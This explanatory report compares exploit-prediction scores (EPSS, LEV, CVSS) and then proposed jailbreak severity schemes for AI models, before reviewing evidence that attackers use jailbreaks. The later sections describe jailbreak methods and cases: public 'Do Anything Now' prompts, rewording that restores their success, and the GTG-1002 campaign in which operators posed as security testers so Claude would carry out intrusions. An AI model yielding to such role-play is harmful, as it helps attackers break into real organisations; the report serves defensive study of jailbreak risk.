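| CVSS score of 7 or higher | 5,000 | 300 | 300 / 400 = 75% | 300 / 5,000 = 6% |
| EPSS above a low threshold | 600 | 300 | 300 / 400 = 75% | 300 / 600 = 50% |
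| EPSS above a high threshold | 250 | 200 | 200 / 400 = 50% | 200 / 250 = 80% |

The severity rule and the lower EPSS threshold catch the same number of exploited flaws, but the severity rule requires 4,400 more repairs. If the company can make only 250 repairs, the higher threshold is a good way to choose them, but it leaves 200 exploited flaws open. Choosing 250 flaws at random would catch about ten exploited ones.

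The highest severity scores identify few of the flaws that attackers exploit. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found that, in the data behind the first version of EPSS, a rule of patching only flaws with a CVSS score of 10 selected 432 flaws, of which attackers had exploited 41. The rule's efficiency (the share of selected flaws that were exploited) was 9.5%, and its coverage (the share of exploited flaws that it selected) was 14.9%.

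Jacobs and colleagues applied several rules to all flaws published by 1 December 2022 and checked them against attacks over the following 30 days.

| Rule | Share of all flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or higher | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2, 0.037 or higher | About 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS version 3, threshold set to select as many | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
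| EPSS version 3, 0.36 or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Listed in the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Included in Metasploit | About 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

In the same test, patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher reached 82.1% coverage but selected 58.1% of all flaws. EPSS version 3 reached the same coverage by selecting 7.3%. Empirical Security reports a similar gap for version 4. The CVSS rule selected 50.7% of flaws for 74.6% coverage, while EPSS selected about 6% for roughly the same coverage, at 47% efficiency.

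The KEV row makes the catalogue look worse than it is. The catalogue held 866 flaws at the time, so it could not have covered most of the nearly 8,000 for which the sensors detected exploitation attempts. Many of those attempts may have failed or involved products that federal agencies don't use.

EPSS also has an advantage in these tests because the same sensors supply both its training data and the outcomes it is tested against. If a kind of attack never reaches those sensors, the model learns to give low scores to flaws exploited that way, and the test does not count those scores as mistakes. The figures are good evidence that EPSS predicts the attacks its sensors will detect, but weaker evidence that it predicts all attacks.

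The model's probabilities were accurate in the December 2022 test. For example, of the flaws it gave a 30% chance of attack, close to 30% were attacked. Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Low Brier scores are easier to get when events are rare, and giving every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. The model's score is much better than that, but less impressive than its closeness to zero might suggest.

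### From future attacks to past ones

EPSS looks only at the next 30 days. Mell and Spring proposed a way to use its old scores to estimate whether anyone has already observed an attack on a flaw. They call the measure Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, or LEV:

`LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ × d/30)`

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the flaw's EPSS scores at the start of successive 30-day periods, and d is the number of days in the last period, which may be incomplete. Each bracket is the chance that nobody observes an attack in its period. The product of the brackets is the chance that nobody has observed one at all, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that somebody has.

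For example, a flaw might have scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, with the last period having run for only 10 of its 30 days. The last score is therefore scaled to 0.15 × 10/30 = 0.05. The chance of no observed attack is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684, so the LEV value is 1 − 0.684 = 0.316, or about 32%.

Low EPSS scores can add up to a high LEV value over time. A flaw in SupportCandy, a WordPress plugin, had an EPSS score no higher than 0.16 at any of the 20 points that Mell and Spring used, but its LEV value was 0.70.

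The formula has a "greater than or equal to" sign because Mell and Spring consider EPSS scores too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. A successful attack makes more attacks likely because it shows that the exploit works and that attackers can reach vulnerable machines, but the model uses little information about past attacks.

This lower bound depends on how attacks are spread across flaws. For example, 100 flaws might each score 0.05 every month for 20 months. If attackers exploit the same five flaws every month, each monthly forecast is accurate and only five flaws are exploited in total, but the formula gives an expected total of 64. Mell and Spring acknowledge that wrongly assuming independence could cause errors. They say the margin of error is unknown because no public dataset records when attackers first exploited each flaw and which flaws they never exploited.

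LEV's estimates also depend heavily on which EPSS scores are used. For the 66,125 flaws that had EPSS version 3 scores from the start, the expected number of exploited flaws was 1,006, or 1.5%. For all 273,979 flaws on the CVE list, the expected share was 14.6%, but that estimate uses scores from earlier, less accurate versions of EPSS, and the older flaws have no scores for their first years.

LEV cannot replace a list of known exploited flaws, because even a list of every flaw with an LEV value above 0.1 would cover at most 60% of the KEV catalogue. It is more useful for finding flaws that such lists may be missing. Several hundred flaws had values close to 1, and many of them were not on the lists that Mell and Spring tested. An analyst would still have to check each one, since a high value can come from automated attempts to exploit machines that no longer have the flaw.

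### What the sensors miss

Most of the sensors behind version 3 were on public-facing networks and detected attacks by their signatures. They missed attacks for which nobody had written a signature, and they were poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices, factory equipment or cars. For example, Jacobs and colleagues say their data would be unlikely to show attacks on a flaw in the keyless entry systems of certain cars, even if thieves were using it. The sensors also cannot distinguish a criminal's attack from a researcher's test, although the developers believe tests make up little of the activity.

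In reply, the developers argue that the data represent mass exploitation well because they come from hundreds of thousands of sensors worldwide. Version 4 fills part of the gap with data from malware and individual machines, and F5 Labs, the research arm of a networking company, has joined as another data partner. Targeted attacks that use a flaw against a handful of victims remain hard to detect.

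*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's list held 4,599 exploited flaws, nearly three times as many as CISA's catalogue but well under half the number EPSS's sensors had recorded by the end of 2022. A model could therefore cover nearly all the exploited flaws on one list and miss many on another.

### Do scores rise in time?

A forecast of exploitation is most useful before the first attack. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) looked up the EPSS scores of 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalogue on the first of each month before CISA listed them. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5 on any of those dates, and 8.3% had reached 0.9. Another 22.4% had no score before the listing.

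These results are poor, but a threshold of 0.5 is strict. Version 3 matched the coverage of the common severity rule at a threshold of 0.088, so a team using that threshold would have patched many flaws that this study counts as missed. The data also include scores from the weaker first two versions. EPSS could not have scored a flaw in time if attackers used it before it had a CVE number. Leaving out the flaws without an earlier score raises the share that reached 0.5 to about 26%. Monthly readings can also miss a brief rise in a flaw's score.

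The study's use of KEV dates also makes EPSS look better than it should. As *Ties at the Top* (2026) cautions, these dates show when CISA listed a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. A score that rose between the attack and the listing counts as an early warning, even though the rise came too late for the first victims.

Koscinski and colleagues also compared scoring systems on 600 flaws from four of Microsoft's monthly releases. Thirteen were in the KEV catalogue. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7 or higher, while EPSS gave only one a score above 0.1. But a team that used a CVSS threshold of 7 would have had to fix more than 300 of the 600 flaws. Thirteen exploited flaws are also too few to settle which system is better.

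A separate study by Parla, which ReversingLabs covered, found that EPSS occasionally identified dangerous flaws before CISA listed them, but not reliably enough to use alone.

EPSS scores can come late partly because inputs such as exploit code, references and online discussion tend to build up after a flaw becomes public. When attackers strike on the day of disclosure, as they often do, that day's score is based on almost no data. FIRST's advice to go by evidence of exploitation once it exists is reasonable, but it doesn't protect a team from a surprise first attack. EPSS is more useful for the many flaws that nobody attacks in the first few days.

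Scores also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. On 15 June 2026, the day version 5 came out, one flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71% (cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*) and another's fell from 0.52% to 0.23% (cvelogic's *CVE-2025-5813*), probably because of the new model. Neither change would matter to most teams, because all four scores are below 1%, but a company that sends an alert whenever a score rises tenfold would have sent one for the first flaw.

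*Ties at the Top* compared the priority lists a team would get 7 days and 30 days after flaws appeared in the US national database. The lists based on CVSS changed more than those based on EPSS. Across the full ranking, however, the largest shifts in rank were bigger under EPSS. The list of urgent flaws can therefore stay stable while flaws further down move a lot, and some of those may be approaching the threshold.

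### Free scores from a closed model

Anyone can download current and past EPSS scores, but FIRST does not publish the code or data behind them. CERT/CC objected in 2022 that only a handful of people had access to the code and data, and that even most members of FIRST's EPSS interest group did not. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the performance figures the developers chose to release.

The developers couldn't have built the model from public data alone. According to Jacobs and colleagues, security companies agreed to share proprietary attack records to help develop a model whose scores would be public. Publishing the scores also lets outsiders partly check the model, as Koscinski and colleagues did without seeing the code. A full check would need independent attack records, which are much harder to get than the scores.

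Openness would also carry risks. Attackers might plant fake exploit code or posts to push scores up, or concentrate on flaws with low scores because defenders leave them for later. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence for either in 2023 and thought that the variety of sources would limit manipulation. AI tools now produce fake proofs of concept, which makes the first risk more serious. Exploit code strongly influences EPSS scores, so fakes could distort them even when nobody intends to mislead EPSS. Version 5's improved detection of exploit code should help, although Empirical Security has not published a test of how it handles fakes.

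### The same score for every owner

EPSS gives a flaw the same score whether a company runs the affected program on a thousand public servers or on none. A high score means that someone will probably see an attack on the flaw. In a 2024 study by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, reported in Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, fewer than 5% of exploits reached more than one in ten organisations. For most companies, the chance of facing an attack on a particular flaw is therefore well below the flaw's EPSS score.

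Jay Jacobs, who leads work on EPSS, told ReversingLabs that the model measures only the probability of exploitation activity. Teams have to add what they know about their own machines. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* offers ways to combine the score with other factors in a decision tree, and Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* invites customers to try its models on their own data. Using local data addresses this limitation more directly, but it requires attack records that small organisations rarely have.

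### What an exploit predictor needs

Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* describes a calibrated exploitation forecast as expensive to build. Much of the difficulty lies in the data, which developers link by CVE number. The number lets them match an attack on a GreyNoise honeypot with exploit code on GitHub and a product in the national database, and recognise when two sensors have detected the same exploit. Problems without a stable identifier are left out. ReversingLabs notes that this makes EPSS of little use to software suppliers and incident responders, who often deal with flaws that have no CVE number and may never get one.

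Training the model also requires many examples of attacked flaws. Version 3 had 12,243, collected over six and a half years, but attacks on some kinds of product were still too rare or too hard to see. It also takes examples of flaws that nobody attacked, which are less certain because an unobserved attack looks the same in the data as no attack.

Finally, someone other than the software's maker must be able to see the attacks. EPSS can draw on several companies' sensors because attacks cross networks that those companies monitor, so no single maker decides what enters the record. An independent test would need data from other observers that the developers had not used for training. Mell and Spring asked companies for such a dataset in 2025 to test LEV.

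## Do jailbreak ratings take account of public availability and actual use?

In the two main jailbreak rating schemes that AI companies proposed in 2026, a jailbreak's score rises when its method becomes public, but neither scheme scores its use in attacks. Under CISA's current rules for federal agencies, by contrast, an observed attack usually shortens the deadline for fixing a software flaw, while public exploit code has no direct effect on the deadline.

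### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic published the earlier of the two schemes shortly after the dispute over Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and write a demonstration exploit. The US government lifted its export controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

The government had treated the finding as serious by restricting a three-day-old product. Anthropic called it minor because the other models it tested could do the same. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls it "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", which places it well below a universal jailbreak and leaves open whether it was a jailbreak at all.

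Anthropic says it proposed a shared scale because there was no agreed standard for what makes a jailbreak severe. The scale would let developers and governments discuss each jailbreak in the same terms.

Anthropic's defence addressed what the technique added to existing tools, but not who else could have obtained it or whether anyone had used it in an attack. A jailbreak may be circulating among criminals even if it adds little, or be known only to its finders even if it adds a great deal.

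### Anthropic's draft scale

The draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), was out by 4 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered it in the trade press. Resilient Cyber says that the scale is explicitly modelled on CVSS and that Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of its Glasswing partner programme. The company whose researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak is therefore helping to write the scale.

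CJS has five levels: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to determine its level.

- **Capability gain** is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already within reach, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score is 4, for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if an attacker needs expert knowledge to tell the good output from the bad.
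- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique in the first place.

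Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that gives an experienced hacker excellent help, but only after hours of careful prompting, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which helps to explain why raters add the scores. On a logarithmic scale, each extra point multiplies seriousness by a fixed factor. If that factor were three (an invented figure), two more points for discoverability would make a jailbreak nine times as serious. But being easier to find doesn't make a jailbreak more serious if it gives attackers nothing new. The draft covers this case with a separate rule that stops scoring when capability gain is 0 and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

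For any other jailbreak, the sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to limit the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak is considerably worse in combination with others that remain open.

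The last reason allows for combinations of weaknesses, which the federal patching table does not. The list is also open-ended, so a rater could raise the level because attackers are using the jailbreak. But Anthropic doesn't give such use as an example, and two raters could treat the same report of misuse differently.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging component in many Java programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on servers. Anthropic uses it in three hypothetical examples in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw.

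Two of the examples take place in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell, so the jailbreak provides a real capability gain and gets a more severe rating. The third involves a present-day model. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three examples, but the tools available to attackers have improved.

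Publication can therefore raise or lower a CJS rating. Publishing the jailbreak technique raises its discoverability score, while publishing the software flaw that the model found may reduce the capability gain, in this case to nothing. A news report that "the details are now public" would be little help to a rater unless it specified which details.

A jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell today may only be reproducing it from its training data. But if the same jailbreak also gets the model to find unknown flaws, a CJS-0 rating based on Log4Shell would be far too low. Raters need to test what the jailbreak makes possible in general, which takes much longer than checking one output.

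The rule favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute over Fable 5. If every other model could do what Amazon demonstrated, and the technique unlocked nothing more, its capability gain was about zero and it would rate CJS-0, however many people knew about it. But the evidence about other models came from Anthropic's own tests. A rater who found that Fable 5 did the same task more reliably than other models, or with less expert help, could reasonably give the technique a higher score.

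Anthropic's list of blocked uses treats the two parts of Amazon's finding differently. Anthropic classes identifying vulnerabilities as low-risk when other models or tools can already do it, but classes developing exploits as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models could write. Amazon's demonstration exploit could therefore be something Anthropic means to block and also the product of a jailbreak with a severity of None. A developer may have good reasons to block a whole category of requests even though some of them would do no extra harm. Showing that a model broke its rules therefore doesn't show that the jailbreak was severe, though people could easily have confused the two claims in June.

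### How publication changes the score

Discoverability is the part of CJS that most resembles the CVSS value for a public proof of concept. A CVSS base score is based on the assumption that attacks are happening, and it stays the same until a team lowers it. Under CJS, by contrast, a jailbreak that only a trusted reporter knows about scores 0 for discoverability, and the score rises if the technique becomes more widely known. Discoverability is also a standard part of the CJS total, whereas most organisations skip the optional CVSS metric. In principle, public availability should therefore affect jailbreak ratings more often than it affects the severity scores that software teams use.

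The scoring rule gives a jailbreak full marks if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gives a jailbreak 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. As worded, an easy-to-find jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential qualifies for both scores.

This case may be common. AI Frontiers cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. When the techniques are public, other people can combine them even if one reporter stays silent. The OpenSSH developers gave up long embargoes for a similar reason. It would be safer to give an easy jailbreak full marks, regardless of who knows about it.

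But if most jailbreaks are that easy to find, most will get the top discoverability score, and the score will do little to separate urgent cases from the rest. Software teams already have this problem with high severity scores.

The confidentiality rule also makes the rating depend on what the reporter does. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A jailbreak that is submitted this way and stays private can score 0 for discoverability, then get the maximum score on the day its finder publishes it, although the technique hasn't changed. This is a sensible way to describe the risk at each date, but it also gives a developer that wants low ratings a reason to keep reporters quiet for longer than it needs to prepare a fix.

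### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Like CJS, the framework covers cyber jailbreaks. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* adds that the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. The article also describes what the lowest and highest scores mean.

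| Category | Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could with no safeguards |
| Severity | Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
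| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Raters combine the severity and likelihood scores into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain is the most important component and limits how far the others can raise or lower the rating. Publication can therefore raise the rating only within those limits. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new stays at the bottom of the scale even if everyone knows about it, while one with a large capability gain should keep a fairly high rating even if it is very hard to find.

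A jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, but the developer should deal with it through ordinary measures, such as platform rules and standard security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model help flood a website with traffic until it fails. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market or use a model with weaker safeguards, so the jailbreak adds nothing. It would score higher if it produced a better attack than the ones for sale.

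As in CJS, the baseline changes as other models and tools improve, so a rating means little without a date. If a developer published an open-weight model that matched a jailbroken one, the jailbreak's capability gain would fall to zero. Raters would need to recheck old ratings whenever a strong model came out or someone published a technique.

As Tom's Hardware describes the capability gain scale, a score of 0 is based on comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, while a score of 3 is based on comparing it with the same model running without safeguards. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a fairly weak model therefore fits the description of a 3, because the model now does everything it can, and also of a 0, because other tools do it better. The Forum presumably means the comparison with other tools to come first, since it treats a jailbreak with no advantage over them as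 outside the scale. It could make this explicit before the final version.

The Forum's four components match Anthropic's four axes one for one. Tom's Hardware calls the documents "strikingly similar" and suggests that Anthropic may have helped write the newer one, though it found no confirmation. Unlike Anthropic's framework, the Forum's bases a score of 0 for ease of discovery on how hard the jailbreak is to find. An easily found jailbreak would not score 0 just because its reporter kept it private, so the Forum avoids the conflict in Anthropic's wording.

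The category name "likelihood" could mislead readers who know software security. EPSS bases its forecasts on recorded attacks, while the Forum's category measures how easily someone could find and use a jailbreak. Ease probably makes attacks more likely, but many easy jailbreaks may interest no attacker. In both press accounts of the framework, none of the four components depends on whether anyone has used the jailbreak in an attack.

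### The CNAS, 0DIN and OWASP schemes

CNAS, the Washington think tank, proposed describing jailbreaks by their universality, their depth, what they unlock and their diffusion, which is how far they have spread. It also distinguishes between a published technique and a published prompt. Kumari reports, for example, that Microsoft researchers described a technique called Crescendo in 2024. Anyone can read about it, but using it against a particular model still takes some work, which a tested prompt would save. In CJS or the Forum's framework, publishing the technique affects the discovery score, and publishing a ready-made prompt may also affect the ease-of-use score.

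How widely a jailbreak spreads doesn't show how often attackers use it. People share jailbreaks out of curiosity, and researchers publish them as warnings, so a jailbreak can spread widely without harming anyone. A criminal group may also keep a productive one to itself.

0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula instead of levels. 0DIN says it built its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) to give jailbreaks the common language that CVSS gave software flaws. The score runs from 0 to 10:

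`JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)`

BV is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT is the share of prohibited subjects to which people can adapt it. FD (fidelity) measures how much prohibited content the model produces. In the example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak affects three of five developers and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24) = 6.95.

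Thal (2026) says in *JEF Framework Expansion* that the score standardises how 0DIN sorts and discloses reports. The score has no term for whether a jailbreak has been published or used in attacks. Publication could even lower the score. If it led two of the three affected developers to fix their models, leaving one developer and two models exposed, the score would fall to 5.2. The lower score would fairly reflect that fewer models were exposed, but users of those two models might be in more danger than before because more people would know the technique.

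JEF also does not measure capability gain. A jailbreak that gets a model to repeat something from a textbook can score as high as one that yields new and dangerous knowledge, if the model says as much about a prohibited subject in both cases. Thal lists drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright among the subjects tested. In a test like Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the JEF score would stay the same even as other tools improved. This makes JEF scores easier to compare over time, but less informative about how much a jailbreak helps an attacker.

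OWASP, the software security organisation, has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that builds on CVSS and deals mainly with AI agents, which are programs that let a model act through other software. CVSS already has a metric for exploit maturity, so a scheme built on it could record attacks there. But OWASP's scheme largely scores the system around the model, such as an agent's permissions, and that score does not rate a technique for getting past a developer's safeguards.

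### One jailbreak at three dates

A made-up case shows how publication and attacks affect ratings under the schemes. A researcher spends months and a large computing budget finding a jailbreak. With it, a skilled user can get the strongest affected model to do almost anything it could do without safeguards, from finding new vulnerabilities to writing malware. No other available tool does as well. The jailbreak also matches all the figures in 0DIN's example. The researcher reports it privately in January, someone else publishes the full technique in March, and in May a developer finds that criminals have used it in a real attack. Nobody has fixed the affected models, and rival tools have not improved.

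For comparison, the last row of the table repeats the CVSS 4.0 scores from the earlier example of exploit maturity.

| Scheme | January: private report | March: technique published | May: attack observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS, discoverability score | 0 | Full marks | Full marks |
| Forum framework, four scores added | 6 out of 12 | 9 out of 12 | 9 out of 12 |
| JEF | 6.95 | 6.95 | 6.95 |
| CVSS 4.0, for a software flaw | 8.1 | 8.9 | 9.3 |

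In the Forum's framework, the jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 3 for scope, and 0 for ease of deployment because it needs a skilled user. Only the score for ease of discovery changes, rising from 0 to 3 in March. Whether this raises the final rating depends on where the Forum places the boundaries between ratings and on the minimum rating that capability gain sets. In CJS, the extra points for discoverability likewise raise the level only if they push the total over a boundary.

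The May attack changes none of the jailbreak scores directly, but it might do so indirectly. If the criminals had written and shared a program that let novices use the technique, the Forum's score for ease of deployment could rise from 0 to 3, and the total to 12. The score would rise because the program was available, so it would rise just as much if a researcher had written and shared the program and nobody had attacked with it.

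The result would be more troubling if the attack came first. Suppose that in February, before anyone publishes the technique, a well-funded group finds it independently and starts using it. Under CJS, a rater who learned of the attack would have good reason to reconsider the discoverability score of 0, since at least one attacker has the technique. Under the Forum's framework, the score might correctly stay at 0, because finding the jailbreak took a lot of money. A jailbreak that a capable attacker uses every day could then have a lower total than the same jailbreak would have if it were public but never used in an attack.

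Capability gain would probably keep the rating fairly high in this case, but the low score for discovery would still mislead anyone who read "likelihood" as the chance of an attack.

### Reasons for leaving attacks out

Attacks should arguably be kept out of a jailbreak rating. A severity score should describe what a technique can do, and the criminals' attack in May did not make the technique more capable. Other information can then help a developer set priorities, as EPSS and the KEV catalogue do for software. Attacks are also harder to check than the other components. An outside researcher can test how broad a jailbreak is or search for a published copy, but normally only the company that runs the model can see who has used the jailbreak. If ratings included attacks, two honest raters with different access could give the same jailbreak different scores, which already happens with exploit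 maturity in CVSS.

The argument about severity is weaker for these schemes than for a CVSS base score, because CJS and the Forum's framework both include components unrelated to what a jailbreak can do once it works. For example, a jailbreak's score rises when someone posts it online because more people can use it, even though it is no more powerful. If public availability belongs in the rating, evidence that criminals have used the jailbreak is at least as relevant. The argument about access is better, because a rating that several companies share needs components that all of them can assess. A separate field for observed use, with its source and date, would keep the shared score comparable and preserve the evidence.

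Evidence of actual use would add the most to a rating when raters score capability gain as low. They may judge that a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new because a better tool exists elsewhere. Attackers might still use the jailbreak because the better tool costs more, is harder to use, or is unknown to them. If criminals used the jailbreak regularly, raters would have reason to check whether they had underestimated its value.

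A low score for capability gain can be right even if attackers use the jailbreak. If they would have done the same damage with another tool, blocking the jailbreak would inconvenience them without preventing much harm. To check the score, a rater would have to find out what the attackers did after the developer blocked the jailbreak. If they switched to another model and carried on as before, the score was probably right. If their attacks became slower or less successful, the jailbreak had helped them more than the score implied.

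Even if the schemes counted attacks, they would not give some misuse a useful rating. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, so a jailbreak that criminals used every day to write scam messages would probably fall outside CJS. The Forum's framework has a similar limit because it rates jailbreaks by the cyberattacks they make possible.

According to Kumari, Microsoft says that the severity of an incident should be judged by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or automated actions triggered by a model, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. This method takes full account of actual use, but it scores incidents that have already happened, so it would not help a developer with fifty open jailbreaks and no known incidents decide which to fix first. After an incident, the developer could record it against the jailbreak involved, provided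 its logs are good enough to identify the technique.

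## What evidence is there that attackers use jailbreaks?

Attackers do use jailbreaks. In one case that Anthropic reported in detail, an espionage group got the company's Claude model to help attack about 30 organisations by claiming the work was security testing. Most other published evidence shows criminals and spies misusing AI models, but not whether they had to get past a safeguard.

### Four grades of evidence

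The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Grade | What someone has to show | Nearest equivalent for a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | A jailbreak prompt is public | Public exploit code |
| Attempted | An attacker tried the jailbreak on a live model | An attempted attack, which EPSS counts even if it fails |
| Successful | The model gave the attacker help that its safeguards should have blocked | Confirmed exploitation |
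| Harmful | The attacker used that help against a target outside the model | A break-in traced to the flaw |

A successful jailbreak attempt is the closest equivalent to an entry in the KEV catalogue, because CISA requires evidence of exploitation but not of damage. For the two to be comparable, the person using the jailbreak must also be an attacker, not a researcher or a curious user.

Evidence that a jailbreak worked and evidence of the harm that followed are usually held by different parties. An AI provider's logs can show that a safeguard failed but rarely what the user did next, while a victim's logs can show the break-in but not what the attacker typed into a model beforehand. A report may therefore have convincing evidence of the harm and none of the jailbreak, or the reverse. It may also be unclear whether the attacker needed a jailbreak, since the model might have answered a plain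 request.

### Prompts posted in public

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels. At least 803 accounts had shared jailbreaks. Of these, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days.

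Shen and colleagues use "in the wild" to mean only that the prompts circulated in public. The collection doesn't show that attackers used any of the 1,405 prompts against real targets.

The researchers also tested whether the prompts worked. They had GPT-4 write 390 questions that OpenAI's rules told its models not to answer, then put them to six models with 55 of the jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 68.5% on average with one, and 99.8% with the most effective one. The questions covered malware and fraud, but also legal opinions, health advice and political lobbying. The jailbreaks succeeded most often on the political lobbying questions. The tests show that many public prompts could get past safeguards in a laboratory, but not that anyone had used the answers to cause harm.

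Counting public prompts is also a poor way to tell which ones attackers favour. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it where others might notice. Other prompts stayed online after they had largely stopped working. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rate of about 71% of the tested prompts fell below 10%. However, changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

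### The 832 banned accounts

Provider logs are better evidence because they record what people asked for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 recorded actions.

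About 560 accounts, or 67%, had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

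The score adds the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so an account can score fairly high without a known victim. Guru and colleagues designed it this way so that malware written with Claude would count before anyone deployed it. That suits a team that wants to catch dangerous users early, but the 56.1% is therefore not a share of successful attacks.

Guru and colleagues picked the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because these had records detailed enough to classify, so the sample isn't random either. The study can't show how common cyber misuse is among Claude's users, and it may over-represent people who used Claude heavily or hid their aims badly.

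Guru and colleagues do not say how many of the accounts used a jailbreak. Some users may have had to trick Claude, while others may have asked for code that looked innocent or that no safeguard covered at the time. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its usage policy, which a user can do without defeating any technical barrier. The study is good evidence that attackers find Claude useful, but apart from what it adds about one espionage campaign, it doesn't document any particular jailbreak succeeding. Outsiders can browse the combined results, and Verizon included some in its 2026 breach report, but the data are anonymised and readers can't inspect the underlying conversations.

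### The GTG-1002 campaign

That campaign is the strongest case among these sources. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The system divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, including searching networks, trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

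The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic describes this as role-play and social engineering. It was also a jailbreak in the usual sense, because it got Claude to give help that its training was meant to prevent. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak led to break-ins at real organisations.

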